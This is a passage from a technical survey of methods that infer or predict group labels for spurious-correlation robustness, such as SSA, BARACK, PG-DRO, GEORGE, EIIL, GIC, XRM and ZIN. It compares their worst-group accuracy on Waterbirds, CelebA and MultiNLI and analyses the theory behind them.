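| Group | Labelled half | Unlabelled examples | Used with one shared threshold | Used with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 213 | 47,750 | 45,897 | 501 |
| Non-blond men | 206 | 44,617 | 43,201 | 528 |
| Blond women | 71 | 15,240 | 15,344 | 681 |
| Blond men | 4 | 906 | 712 | 716 |

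Blond men have 716 examples, made up of 712 confident predictions and four labelled images, so the rule allows 716 − 213 = 503 unlabelled non-blond women. The published count is 501. The other counts differ slightly more from the rule, perhaps because SSA updates the thresholds at every training step. Blond men make up 0.7% of the pseudo-labelled examples with a shared threshold and 29.5% with separate thresholds.

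The shared threshold also accepted 104 more images as "blond women" than the data contain. Since the class label is known, the extra images must show blond men whom the predictor misclassified as women with high confidence.

The thresholds apply only while the predictor is training. Afterwards, SSA gives every training example its most likely attribute, however uncertain the prediction.

The next table shows the predictor's accuracy on the attribute for the smallest and largest groups in CelebA, with label budgets of 5% and 10% of the validation set.

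| How the predictor was trained | Blond men, 5% | Non-blond women, 5% | Blond men, 10% | Non-blond women, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 68.7% | 88.0% | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Pseudo-labels, shared threshold | 67.8% | 92.2% | 76.4% | 94.2% |
| Pseudo-labels, separate thresholds (SSA) | 75.7% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 89.5% |
| SSA without the three-way split | 71.7% | 83.4% | 76.3% | 86.9% |

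At the smaller budget, pseudo-labels with a shared threshold helped the largest group and slightly hurt the smallest. Separate thresholds gained more than 7 points on blond men at both budgets but lost 5 to 9 points on non-blond women. The three-way split also helped blond men but made little difference on Waterbirds.

### Results as the label budget shrinks

Nam and colleagues compared SSA with JTT by worst-group test accuracy, using the same fractions of the validation set for each. The JTT figures come from Liu and colleagues.

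| Validation labels used | Waterbirds: JTT | Waterbirds: SSA | CelebA: JTT | CelebA: SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% | 86.7% |

In Nam and colleagues' own runs, group DRO with true attribute labels on the whole training set reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. SSA matches these results when it uses the full labelled validation set, and on MultiNLI both methods score 76.6%. For CelebA, group DRO needs attribute labels on 182,637 training and validation images. SSA comes within 1.8 points of it with 993 labels and matches it with about 2,000.

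JTT's scores on CelebA hardly change with the number of labels. The first 993 are enough to choose its settings, and the other 18,874 don't improve its score, though they raise SSA's by 3 points. On Waterbirds, 5% of the validation set is only 60 images, about seven of them waterbirds on land. That seems to be too few for tuning JTT, whose score drops by more than 10 points, while SSA's drops by 2. The JTT figures come from single runs, though, so some of that drop may be chance.

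SSA needs extra computing time to train its three predictors. This took about nine hours on Waterbirds, where the group DRO stage took 2.3 hours, and about six hours on CelebA, where the group DRO stage took 12.

Nam and colleagues also replaced group DRO with CnC's contrastive stage, choosing positives and negatives by the predicted attribute:

| Second stage | Waterbirds: true attribute | Waterbirds: SSA's prediction | CelebA: true attribute | CelebA: SSA's prediction |
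|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 89.8% |
| CnC's contrastive stage | 90.0% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 87.6% |

Neither second stage is better on both datasets. The trained predictor also did not clearly improve on CnC's original clusters, which gave 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. Nam and colleagues' version scored lower on CelebA even with the true attribute, so differences in implementation probably matter more here than the proxy.

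### BARACK: partial labels and an error guarantee

In *BARACK*, Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) developed a simpler version of the same idea at about the same time. Their basic method trains the group predictor on the labelled examples alone, without pseudo-labels. It uses group DRO even for this step, so that the predictor learns to recognise every group. The second stage runs group DRO again, using true group labels where they exist and predicted ones elsewhere.

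The predictor also receives the class label. For a waterbird, it only has to distinguish "waterbird on water" from "waterbird on land", and it assigns zero probability to both landbird groups. Without the class label as input, the final worst-group accuracy often fell by 10 points or more.

Sohoni and colleagues prove a bound on the final model's loss. Let $r$ be the highest error rate of the group predictor on any group, $q$ the smallest group's share of the data and $n$ the number of training examples. With high probability,

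$$L_{\text{worst}}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; L^{*}_{\text{worst}} + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where $L^{*}_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest worst-group loss that any model of this type can achieve, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The second term is sampling error, since the smallest group has only about $qn$ examples.

The term $r/q$ comes from examples that the predictor wrongly places in the smallest group. These can be up to a fraction $r$ of the dataset, while the correctly placed ones are at least $q(1-r)$. Misplaced examples therefore make up at most $r/(q(1-r))$ of the predicted group, which limits how much the average loss can differ between the predicted and true groups. If this difference is at most $\varepsilon$ for every group, minimising the largest predicted-group loss gives a true worst-group loss at most $2\varepsilon$ above the minimum.

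The bound is useful only if $r$ is well below $q$. On Waterbirds, $q$ is 1.2%, while the predictor's error rate on its worst group was 8.5% with 32 labelled examples per group. If it mislabelled the background of 8.5% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, about 90 of them would be grouped with the roughly 51 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. The bound would then provide no guarantee, but the final model still performed well.

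One possible reason is that if the predictor's mistakes are random within each true group, the loss on a predicted group is a blend of the true group's loss and the average loss over all the data. Such mistakes therefore move the objective from group DRO towards ERM, but no further than ERM. To test this, Sohoni and colleagues randomly flipped true labels to match the error rates of BARACK's predictions. The final accuracy was similar in most settings.

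The theory does not show that predicting the missing labels is worthwhile in the first place. With $m$ group-labelled examples, the guarantee for basic BARACK shrinks as $1/(q\sqrt m)$, which is weaker than the $1/\sqrt{qm}$ for running group DRO on the labelled examples and ignoring the rest. The case for prediction comes from the experiments:

| Labelled per group | Total labels | Waterbirds: labelled examples only | Waterbirds: BARACK | CelebA: labelled examples only | CelebA: BARACK |
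|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 76.4% | 83.0% | 56.9% | 81.1% |
| 16 | 128 | 83.9% | 86.9% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| 32 | 256 | 86.9% | 89.6% | 76.6% | 83.8% |
| 64 | 512 | – | – | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The totals count four groups in both the training and validation sets. Waterbirds has no last row because its training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land. Sohoni and colleagues re-ran JTT using every validation label for tuning and got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. BARACK outperforms JTT with 64 labels on CelebA but needs 256 on Waterbirds.

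Annotation takes more work than these totals suggest, because someone must first find equal numbers of examples from each group. Only 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set are men, so finding eight by random sampling means checking about 140 photographs of blond people. Finding 32 waterbirds on land means checking about 600 of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set.

Predicting the attribute from such a small labelled set also relies on a network that already represents the attribute well. When Sohoni and colleagues started from a network pretrained without labels, BARACK's score on Waterbirds fell from 89.6% to 73.3%. Group DRO's score with all the labels fell less, from 90.9% to 79.6%.

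### PG-DRO: probabilities instead of hard labels

SSA and BARACK assign each training example to one group, even if the predictor is barely more confident in that group than in another. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the predictor's probabilities. If $Q_{i,g}$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, PG-DRO minimises

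$$J(\theta) = \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i} Q_{i,g}\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{i,g}$$

If the predictor gives a waterbird in a marsh a 60% probability of a water background and 40% of a land background, the image adds 0.6 of its loss to the waterbird-on-water group and 0.4 to the waterbird-on-land group. If every probability is 0 or 1, the first term is ordinary group DRO. The second term, which Sagawa and colleagues also used, gives small groups more weight, and $C$ sets its strength.

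The predictor trains only on labelled examples, which Ghosal and Li sample by frequency to offset the imbalance between groups. They also tried SSA's predictor, and compared hard labels with probabilities for both:

| Predictor and share of validation labels | Waterbirds: hard | Waterbirds: probabilities | CelebA: hard | CelebA: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only, 100% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
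| Labelled examples only, 5% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| SSA's predictor, 100% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| SSA's predictor, 5% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Probabilities did better in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. With 5% of the validation labels, PG-DRO scores 89.4% on CelebA. This is 0.7 points higher than the score Ghosal and Li report for group DRO with all the labels, but the difference is within the noise.

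The gains may not come entirely from the probabilities. An appendix to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* shows that setting $C$ to 2 instead of 0 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 5.1 points. The hard-label scores for SSA's predictor are identical to those published by Nam and colleagues, who do not list $C$ among the settings they tuned. Clearer evidence that the probabilities help comes from a test on artificial data with 100 labelled examples, where they raised worst-group accuracy from 82.8% to 90.8%.

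The table also casts some doubt on SSA's pseudo-labels, because the simpler predictor did as well or better in every column at the 5% budget. Balanced sampling of the labelled examples may achieve much of what SSA's thresholds do, with far less computation.

Using probabilities instead of hard labels may distort the group weights when groups differ greatly in size. If the predictor gave each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water a 5% chance of being on land, they would add about 53 to the weight of the waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 real members, whereas hard labels would add nothing.

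### Labels for training or labels for tuning

With equal numbers of labels, the comparison between SSA and JTT favours using them to train a predictor rather than to tune settings, whether labels are scarce or plentiful. When there are few labels, worst-group accuracy is too noisy to identify the best settings reliably. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning across many groups, found that with 260 training examples, tuning one method for worst-group loss could give a higher worst-group loss than tuning it for overall loss. When there are many labels, the best settings are already clear and more labels add little, as JTT's flat scores on CelebA show.

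A method that trains on group labels may also need fewer of them for tuning. Idrissi and colleagues found that, across the five best settings from their search, worst-group accuracy varied less for methods that used group information than for those that did not. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) describes a method that remained robust with only 5% to 20% of the validation labels, even though it used all of them both to retrain the final layer and to choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

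Training a predictor is a poor use of labels if the attribute is hard to recognise from a few examples. With eight labels per group on Waterbirds, BARACK averaged 83.0% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so a single run could easily have done much worse than average.

Predicting the attribute can also raise legal or ethical objections when it is a person's gender or religion. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) trains against an unfavourable assignment of the missing labels instead of guessing them. Sohoni and colleagues think this makes its worst-group accuracy substantially lower, though still better than ERM's.

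Above all, SSA requires someone to know already which attribute is spurious, because otherwise it would have nothing to predict. JTT needs this knowledge only for tuning and can run without it. Knowing the attribute can be enough even without labelled examples, since Ghosal and Li reached 89.4% on Waterbirds by giving the attribute's names to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

In medicine, identifying the spurious attribute can require an expert. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays in which tubes and other devices accompany a collapsed lung, and photographs of skin lesions that sometimes include a ruler. For each dataset, they labelled ten images per group by hand. Using representations from a frozen pretrained network, they averaged the labelled images with the attribute and those without it separately, then gave every other image the label of the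 nearer average.

On the X-rays, a simple classifier built on the same representations had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. Reweighting its training examples by the predicted groups raised this to 71.0%, and Nadir and colleagues' contrastive training added only 2 points. On the skin photographs, where the predictor was much less reliable at detecting rulers, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 58.6%, and contrastive training brought it to 65.0%.

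## Inferring groups with no attribute labels

Like JTT and CnC, other methods work without attribute labels on the training set, but they use more information than a list of the first model's errors. Several also need no group labels for tuning.

### Clusters within each class

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced GEORGE, which clusters the representations of an ordinary ERM model. They reasoned that if two groups of the same class had identically distributed representations, the final layer would be equally accurate on both, so a large gap in accuracy means that the groups are at least partly separable.

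GEORGE compresses the representations and clusters each class separately, whereas CnC clusters the whole training set at once. GEORGE chooses the number of clusters automatically, then splits them further because standard clustering tended to miss small clusters. In the second stage, it runs group DRO with the clusters as groups.

On Waterbirds, every run produced a cluster that held at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. At those percentages, the cluster would contain about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and 217 waterbirds on water. JTT's error set contains 49 and 136, respectively, so GEORGE's cluster is not a clear improvement. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, well short of JTT's 86.7%. Much of the shortfall came from how GEORGE decides when to stop training, which it bases on accuracy on the worst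 validation cluster. Sohoni and colleagues had reweighted the validation set to match the training proportions, and without that reweighting GEORGE reached 83.3%.

The choice of representation mattered far more on CelebA. With ERM representations, the best cluster for blond men was only about 14% blond men, and worst-group accuracy was 53.7%. With representations from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, the best cluster was 93% blond men, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. However, BiT representations did worse than ERM representations on the other three datasets, and Sohoni and colleagues had no automatic way to choose between the two.

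Clustering can also find groups that nobody thought to label. In photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE separated benign lesions with a coloured patch in the picture from those without one. In 70% of runs it also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. Training on the clusters did not improve accuracy on those harder lesions, but finding them showed that the classifier's overall score made it look better than it was.

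ExMap instead clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. SPARE, which Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues based on their theory of early training, clusters the images in each class by the network's outputs in an early epoch. It then samples small clusters more often. This clustering can place an image in a minority cluster even if the network already classifies it correctly.

In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) cluster the images in each class by their CLIP representations. They fine-tune an image generator with a separate learned word for each cluster, then generate as many images as the training set contains, favouring rare clusters. They train a classifier on the real and generated images, then retrain its final layer on a second generated set balanced across clusters. SAGE reached 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

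Luo and colleagues measured how often the images in a cluster share the same spurious attribute. On Waterbirds they did 93.7% of the time, but treating each class as a single cluster would give 86.0%. On CelebA the figure was 98.2%, against 58.0% for whole classes, so the clusters clearly separate men from women. The extra training images account for little of SAGE's gain. Without the retrained final layer, they raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Retraining the final layer alone gave up to 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA.

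### Distance to the class centres

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method called NSF, which uses how tightly a class's representations cluster around their average, the class centre. If the spurious feature is strong, majority examples lie close to their own class's centre, while minority examples lie closer to the centre of another class.

A simplified model shows when this works. Suppose a representation consists of a spurious part $Ba$, a core part $y$ and some noise. Both $a$ and $y$ are +1 or −1, they agree with probability $\rho$, and $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature. The squared distance to the example's own class centre, minus the squared distance to the other centre, is

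$$d = -4\left[\,1 + (2\rho - 1)\,B^2\, a y\,\right]$$

For majority examples $ay = 1$, so $d$ is negative. For minority examples $ay = -1$, and $d$ is positive only if $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. With $\rho = 0.95$, as on Waterbirds, $B$ must be above about 1.05, so the spurious feature must be at least slightly stronger than the core one.

Splitting a class by the sign of $d$ separates the examples that a nearest-class-centre classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. NSF's proxy is therefore another kind of error set, and NSF differs from JTT mainly in how it uses that set. It averages the representations in each part of a class, then takes the midpoint of the two averages as a corrected class centre. It learns to rescale the representation so that all examples of the class move towards this centre, and trains a new final layer on equal numbers of examples from the two parts.

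NSF reached 91.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. When Li and colleagues learned the rescaling from random examples instead of the two halves, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 74.0%, so the split is essential. NSF learns the rescaling from validation images without using their attribute labels, but the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, which gives NSF an advantage over JTT.

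### EIIL: the split that most violates invariance

A feature that defines the label should predict it equally well in every part of the data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use this idea in reverse. Their method, EIIL, takes a fixed reference model $f$, usually an ERM model, and searches for two subsets of the training data, called *environments*, between which the meaning of the model's predictions differs most. Let $q_i(e)$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$. EIIL chooses these probabilities to solve

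$$\max_{q}\; \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\rVert_{\,w=1}$$

The number $w$ multiplies the model's output scores, so increasing it makes every prediction more confident. A gradient of zero means the model's overall level of confidence suits that environment.

A model that uses only the background might be right on 95% of images and give each prediction a probability of 95%. Increasing $w$ then lowers the loss on each correct image at a rate of 0.147 and raises it on each wrong one at a rate of 2.80. These effects cancel over the whole dataset, because 0.95 × 0.147 and 0.05 × 2.80 are both 0.14. They also nearly cancel in both halves of a random split. Putting all the correct images in one environment and all the wrong ones in the other gives a gradient of size 0.14 in each, the largest any split can give.

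If the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, EIIL splits the data as JTT does, into the examples the model gets wrong and those it gets right. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues made this split directly, as a faster approximation of EIIL. EIIL's split differs more from JTT's when the model uses a mixture of features, but EIIL is then not guaranteed to find the best split.

The second stage can be any method that accepts environments. With group DRO on Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when group DRO used the true groups. EIIL worked better when the reference model had not finished training, so, like JTT, it requires choosing when to stop training the first model. Creager and colleagues did not test EIIL on CelebA, and later papers report different scores for it on that dataset.

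### GIC: comparing two datasets

GIC obtains its signal from a second dataset. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier to output a guess $\hat a$ at the spurious attribute. The guess should predict the label well in the training data, but its relation to the label should change in a *comparison set* with a different mix of groups. If $H$ is cross-entropy and KL is a measure of how much two distributions differ, GIC minimises

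$$H(y, \hat a) \;-\; \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y \mid \hat a)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. On Waterbirds, the validation set can serve as the comparison set. In the training set 85% of birds on water are waterbirds, but in the validation set only 22% are, so a classifier that detects water earns a large second term. A perfect bird classifier would earn nothing from it, because its guess matches the label in both sets.

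The comparison set doesn't need attribute labels, and a variant of the objective doesn't need class labels either. If there is no second dataset, Han and Zou build one by resampling the training set according to an ERM model's errors.

They combined each guess with the class label to form groups, then tried four methods for the second stage. *Mixup* worked best. It trains the classifier on blends of two images, chosen so that blending breaks the link between class and inferred attribute. The next table compares GIC's groups with those from EIIL and from an ERM model's predictions.

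| Second stage | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: EIIL | Waterbirds: GIC | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: EIIL | CelebA: GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Discard examples until groups are equal | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Upweight inferred minority examples | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% |

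GIC's groups give the best scores in every comparison, but the second stage also matters. On Waterbirds, changing the second stage shifts the score for ERM's groups by 8.2 points, while replacing ERM's groups with GIC's adds between 0.3 and 4.6 points. Using GIC's groups makes almost no difference on Waterbirds when the second stage is upweighting, as in JTT.

The CelebA gains are larger but harder to explain. The comparison set is again the validation set, which has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set. Blond people make up 24.2% of the women in training and 25.2% in validation, so even a perfect gender classifier would gain almost nothing from the second term. Han and Zou point out that GIC reduces to ERM when the two datasets have the same mix. They argue that even a small difference is enough, but something else in the procedure may be helping. They also used validation group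 labels to decide when to stop training.

### XRM: predictions on held-out images

JTT has to stop training its first model before the model memorises the training images. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Discovering Environments with XRM* by training one network on a random half of the training set and a second on the other half, so that every image is new to one of them.

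Holding images out is not enough, because an ordinary network still classifies many minority images correctly. XRM therefore changes labels during training to push both networks towards the spurious feature. For each image, it takes the prediction of the network that did not train on it. If that network gives its preferred class probability $p$, XRM replaces the image's label with that class with probability

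$$\frac{C}{C-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes this is $2p - 1$. If the held-out network is 90% sure that a waterbird on land is a landbird, its label changes to "landbird" with probability 0.8. The other network then trains on the wrong label, relies more on the background, and makes the same kind of mistake on the images that it has not seen. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

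After training, XRM puts an image in the minority environment if either network disagrees with its original label. Combining the two environments with the two classes in Waterbirds gives four groups, which group DRO then uses for training. XRM uses the settings from the run that changed the most labels. It can also sort the validation images into groups, so group DRO needs no true group labels for tuning either.

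Training with XRM's inferred groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% for the true groups in the same experiments. On MultiNLI, XRM's groups gave 72.1%, compared with 73.4% for the true groups. XRM's groups work much better with some second-stage training methods than with others. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded examples to equalise group sizes on Waterbirds, XRM's groups gave 77.7% and the true groups gave 87.1%.

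### Comparing the scores

The next table gives each method's worst-group accuracy, with the ERM baseline from the same paper in brackets. EIIL's CelebA score comes from Han and Zou, and GEORGE's from its standard version with ERM representations.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Tuned with group labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | 76.2% (63.3%) | 53.7% (40.3%) | No |
| EIIL | 78.7% (60.3%) | 81.7% (47.7%) | Yes |
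| GIC with mixup | 86.3% (62.6%) | 89.4% (47.7%) | Yes |
| XRM | 88.1% (66.4%) | 89.1% (54.3%) | No |
| NSF | 91.1% (72.6%) | 84.3% (47.2%) | No |
| SAGE | 89.5% (73.2%) | 85.7% (44.6%) | No |

The ranking depends on the dataset, and the ERM baselines on Waterbirds differ by almost 13 points, so small differences between methods mean little. The last column matters more. Pezeshki and colleagues list JTT without validation group labels at 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, and EIIL at 64.5% and 41.7%. BAM scores much higher, at 89.1% and 80.1%. XRM's clearest advantage over JTT is therefore that it works without those labels, since JTT with them comes within 1.4 points of XRM on Waterbirds.

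### Why the data cannot identify the spurious feature

All these methods face a theoretical limit. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved that inputs and class labels alone are not enough to identify which feature is spurious. For any such dataset, another process with different intended features would have produced the same data.

Their example has two features, which we can think of as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. The label, shape and colour each take two values, and the data look like this:

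| | Colour agrees with label | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape disagrees | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. One explanation is that shape defines the label, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and colour is spurious. The data would then mix two equal sources, with colour agreeing with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Alternatively, colour could define the label, with 15% of the labels wrong and shape spurious, agreeing 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. Both explanations fit the percentages in the table exactly.

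A method given only the mixture must treat the two cases identically, so it will be wrong in one of them. Knowing which source each example came from would reveal the intended feature, because its agreement with the label stays the same across sources.

Lin and colleagues built both versions and tested each model on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table also includes XRM results from Pezeshki and colleagues' own runs on the same two cases. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses known sources to learn features with a stable relation to the label.

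| Method | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| XRM | 71% | 57% |
| IRM, with known sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Best possible using the intended feature | 75% | 85% |

EIIL and XRM help when shape is the intended feature, but they do worse than ERM when colour is, because they train the model to ignore colour.

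JTT and CnC avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the first model learns the spurious feature first, or at least relies on it much more than on the intended one. Creager and colleagues tested the same assumption in EIIL by lowering the share of wrong labels in the coloured-digit data. Once fewer than 10% were wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so ERM learned shape and EIIL failed. EIIL worked well at every noise level when its reference model was programmed to use only colour.

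The other methods also need a similar assumption. XRM requires the spurious feature to be faster to learn, and NSF requires it to be stronger. Li and colleagues tested NSF on CelebA with the roles of hair colour and gender exchanged, and worst-group accuracy still rose slightly, from 90.6% to 92.4%. But that test also replaced the hair-colour labels with gender labels, so it does not show how NSF would perform in Lin and colleagues' example, where the labels stay the same and only the intended feature changes.

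GIC can avoid the limit if it has a real comparison set, because a change in the spurious correlation between the training set and the comparison set is new information. Han and Zou also build a comparison set from an ERM model's errors, but this set adds no such information and again relies on the assumption about the first model.

### Extra information that can settle it

Lin and colleagues also worked out what kind of extra information is enough. Suppose each example comes with a further variable $Z$, such as the time or place of a photograph, and a function $\rho(Z)$ uses it to divide the data into environments. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the lowest loss that a classifier can reach when predicting the label $Y$ from $X$. Their method, ZIN, needs two conditions:

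- For the intended features $X_v$, no division helps: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
- For each spurious feature $X_s$, some division helps: $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for some $\rho$ and some $C > 0$.

Under some further technical assumptions, ZIN selects exactly the intended features if these two conditions hold, and it fails if either is violated. The first condition rules out assigning each training example freely to an environment, as EIIL does. In the coloured digits, such a division could put all the digits whose shape disagrees with the label into one environment, which would make shape look unreliable too. This can't happen in Waterbirds if every label is correct, because the bird then determines the label exactly in any division. That may be one reason group inference works so well there.

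Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on a different CelebA task, recognising smiles, with gender as the spurious attribute. They withheld the gender labels and gave ZIN other annotations, such as youth, eyeglasses and hair colour, as the extra variable. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when it had the gender labels.

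Choosing $Z$ still takes some knowledge of the problem, because $Z$ must not carry information about the label beyond what the intended features provide. In classifying land cover from satellite data, ERM was 58.3% accurate on a new continent. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as the extra variable but only 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to climate itself helping to predict land cover.

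## How errors in the inferred groups affect worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI

A group proxy can miss minority examples, which lowers its recall, or wrongly flag majority examples, which lowers its precision. JTT's error set had a recall of 87.5% and a precision of 19.1% for the worst group on Waterbirds, and Liu and colleagues report 67.1% and 2.2% on MultiNLI. The error set therefore contains most of the worst group on both datasets, but on MultiNLI it also contains about 44 other examples for each one from the worst group.

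Precision limits what upweighting can achieve. Suppose the worst group makes up a share $s$ of the training set. The error set then contains a fraction $sR/P$ of all examples, and repeating each of them $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times changes the group's share to

$$s' = \frac{s\,\big[1 + (\lambda_{\text{up}}-1)R\big]}{1 + (\lambda_{\text{up}}-1)\,sR/P}$$

As $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ grows, $s'$ approaches $P$, so waterbirds on land can never exceed 19.1% of the upweighted data. JTT's factor of 100 brings them to about 16%. On MultiNLI, the limit is 2.2%. Recall does not affect these limits, but it does determine how many different examples are copied.

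### The MultiNLI error set, worked through

The worst group on MultiNLI is neutral pairs with a negation word, which has 1,992 training pairs. If 67.1% of these (1,337) are in the error set and make up 2.2% of it, the error set has about 61,000 pairs, or 30% of the training data. On Waterbirds, the error set is only 5% of the training data. The other rows of this table are based on the enrichment figures from Liu and colleagues, and all derived counts are approximate.

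| Group | Training pairs | Enrichment | In error set | Fraction of group | After upweighting by 6 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 2.2 | 1,300 | 67% | 8,700 | 1.7% |
| Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 1.35 | 22,900 | 40% | 171,900 | 33.7% |
| Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 1.14 | 500 | 34% | 4,100 | 0.8% |
| Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 1.07 | 21,000 | 32% | 171,700 | 33.6% |
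| Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 0.73 | 14,500 | 22% | 139,800 | 27.4% |
| Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 0.19 | 600 | 6% | 14,300 | 2.8% |
| Total | 206,175 | | 60,800 | 30% | 510,400 | |

On MultiNLI, upweighting raises the worst group from 1.0% of the data to 1.7%. About 96% of the examples in the error set contain no negation word, and only 3% are neutral or entailed pairs with a negation word, which are the exceptions to the cue.

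Most of the other errors are on sentence pairs that are hard to classify. The first model gets 30% of its own training data wrong, while a fully trained ERM model gets 18% of the test data wrong. The first model's most common errors are on contradictions without a negation word. The negation cue can explain few of these, because the absence of a negation word lowers the chance of a contradiction only from 33% to 30%.

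A more biased first model would not solve this. A model that labeled every pair with a negation word a contradiction, but was otherwise as accurate as Liu and colleagues' tuned ERM model, would misclassify all 3,513 exceptions. Its recall would be perfect, but it would also misclassify about 34,700 pairs without a negation word, so its precision on the worst group would be about 5%. A pure background rule on Waterbirds makes no such extra errors, because the background gives the right answer on every majority image.

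Upweighting weakens the link between negation words and contradiction on MultiNLI. The share of contradictions falls from 76% to about 53% among pairs with a negation word and rises from 30% to 36% among the other pairs, so the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 17. Upweighting helps despite the error set's low precision because the first model rarely misclassifies contradictions that have a negation word. As a result, about three quarters of the pairs with a negation word in the error set are not contradictions.

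But pairs with a negation word also fall from 7.1% to 5.3% of the data. Copies of misclassified pairs without a negation word make up 69% of the upweighted set, so most of the pairs used to train the final model have little to do with the cue.

If the error set contained exactly the 3,513 exceptions, the same factor of 6 would reduce contradictions to 35% of the pairs with a negation word, close to their share of the other pairs. The worst group would rise to 5.3% of the data, and the training set would grow by only 9% instead of more than doubling.

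### How much accurate groups help on MultiNLI

On MultiNLI, perfect group labels help very little if the second stage only rebalances the data. In a re-run that gave every method the same tuning budget, Idrissi and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 67.6% for ERM, 67.5% for JTT and 78.0% for group DRO. Sampling the true groups equally often gave 69.6%, 2.1 points more than JTT. Discarding sentence pairs until the true groups were equal in size gave 68.9%.

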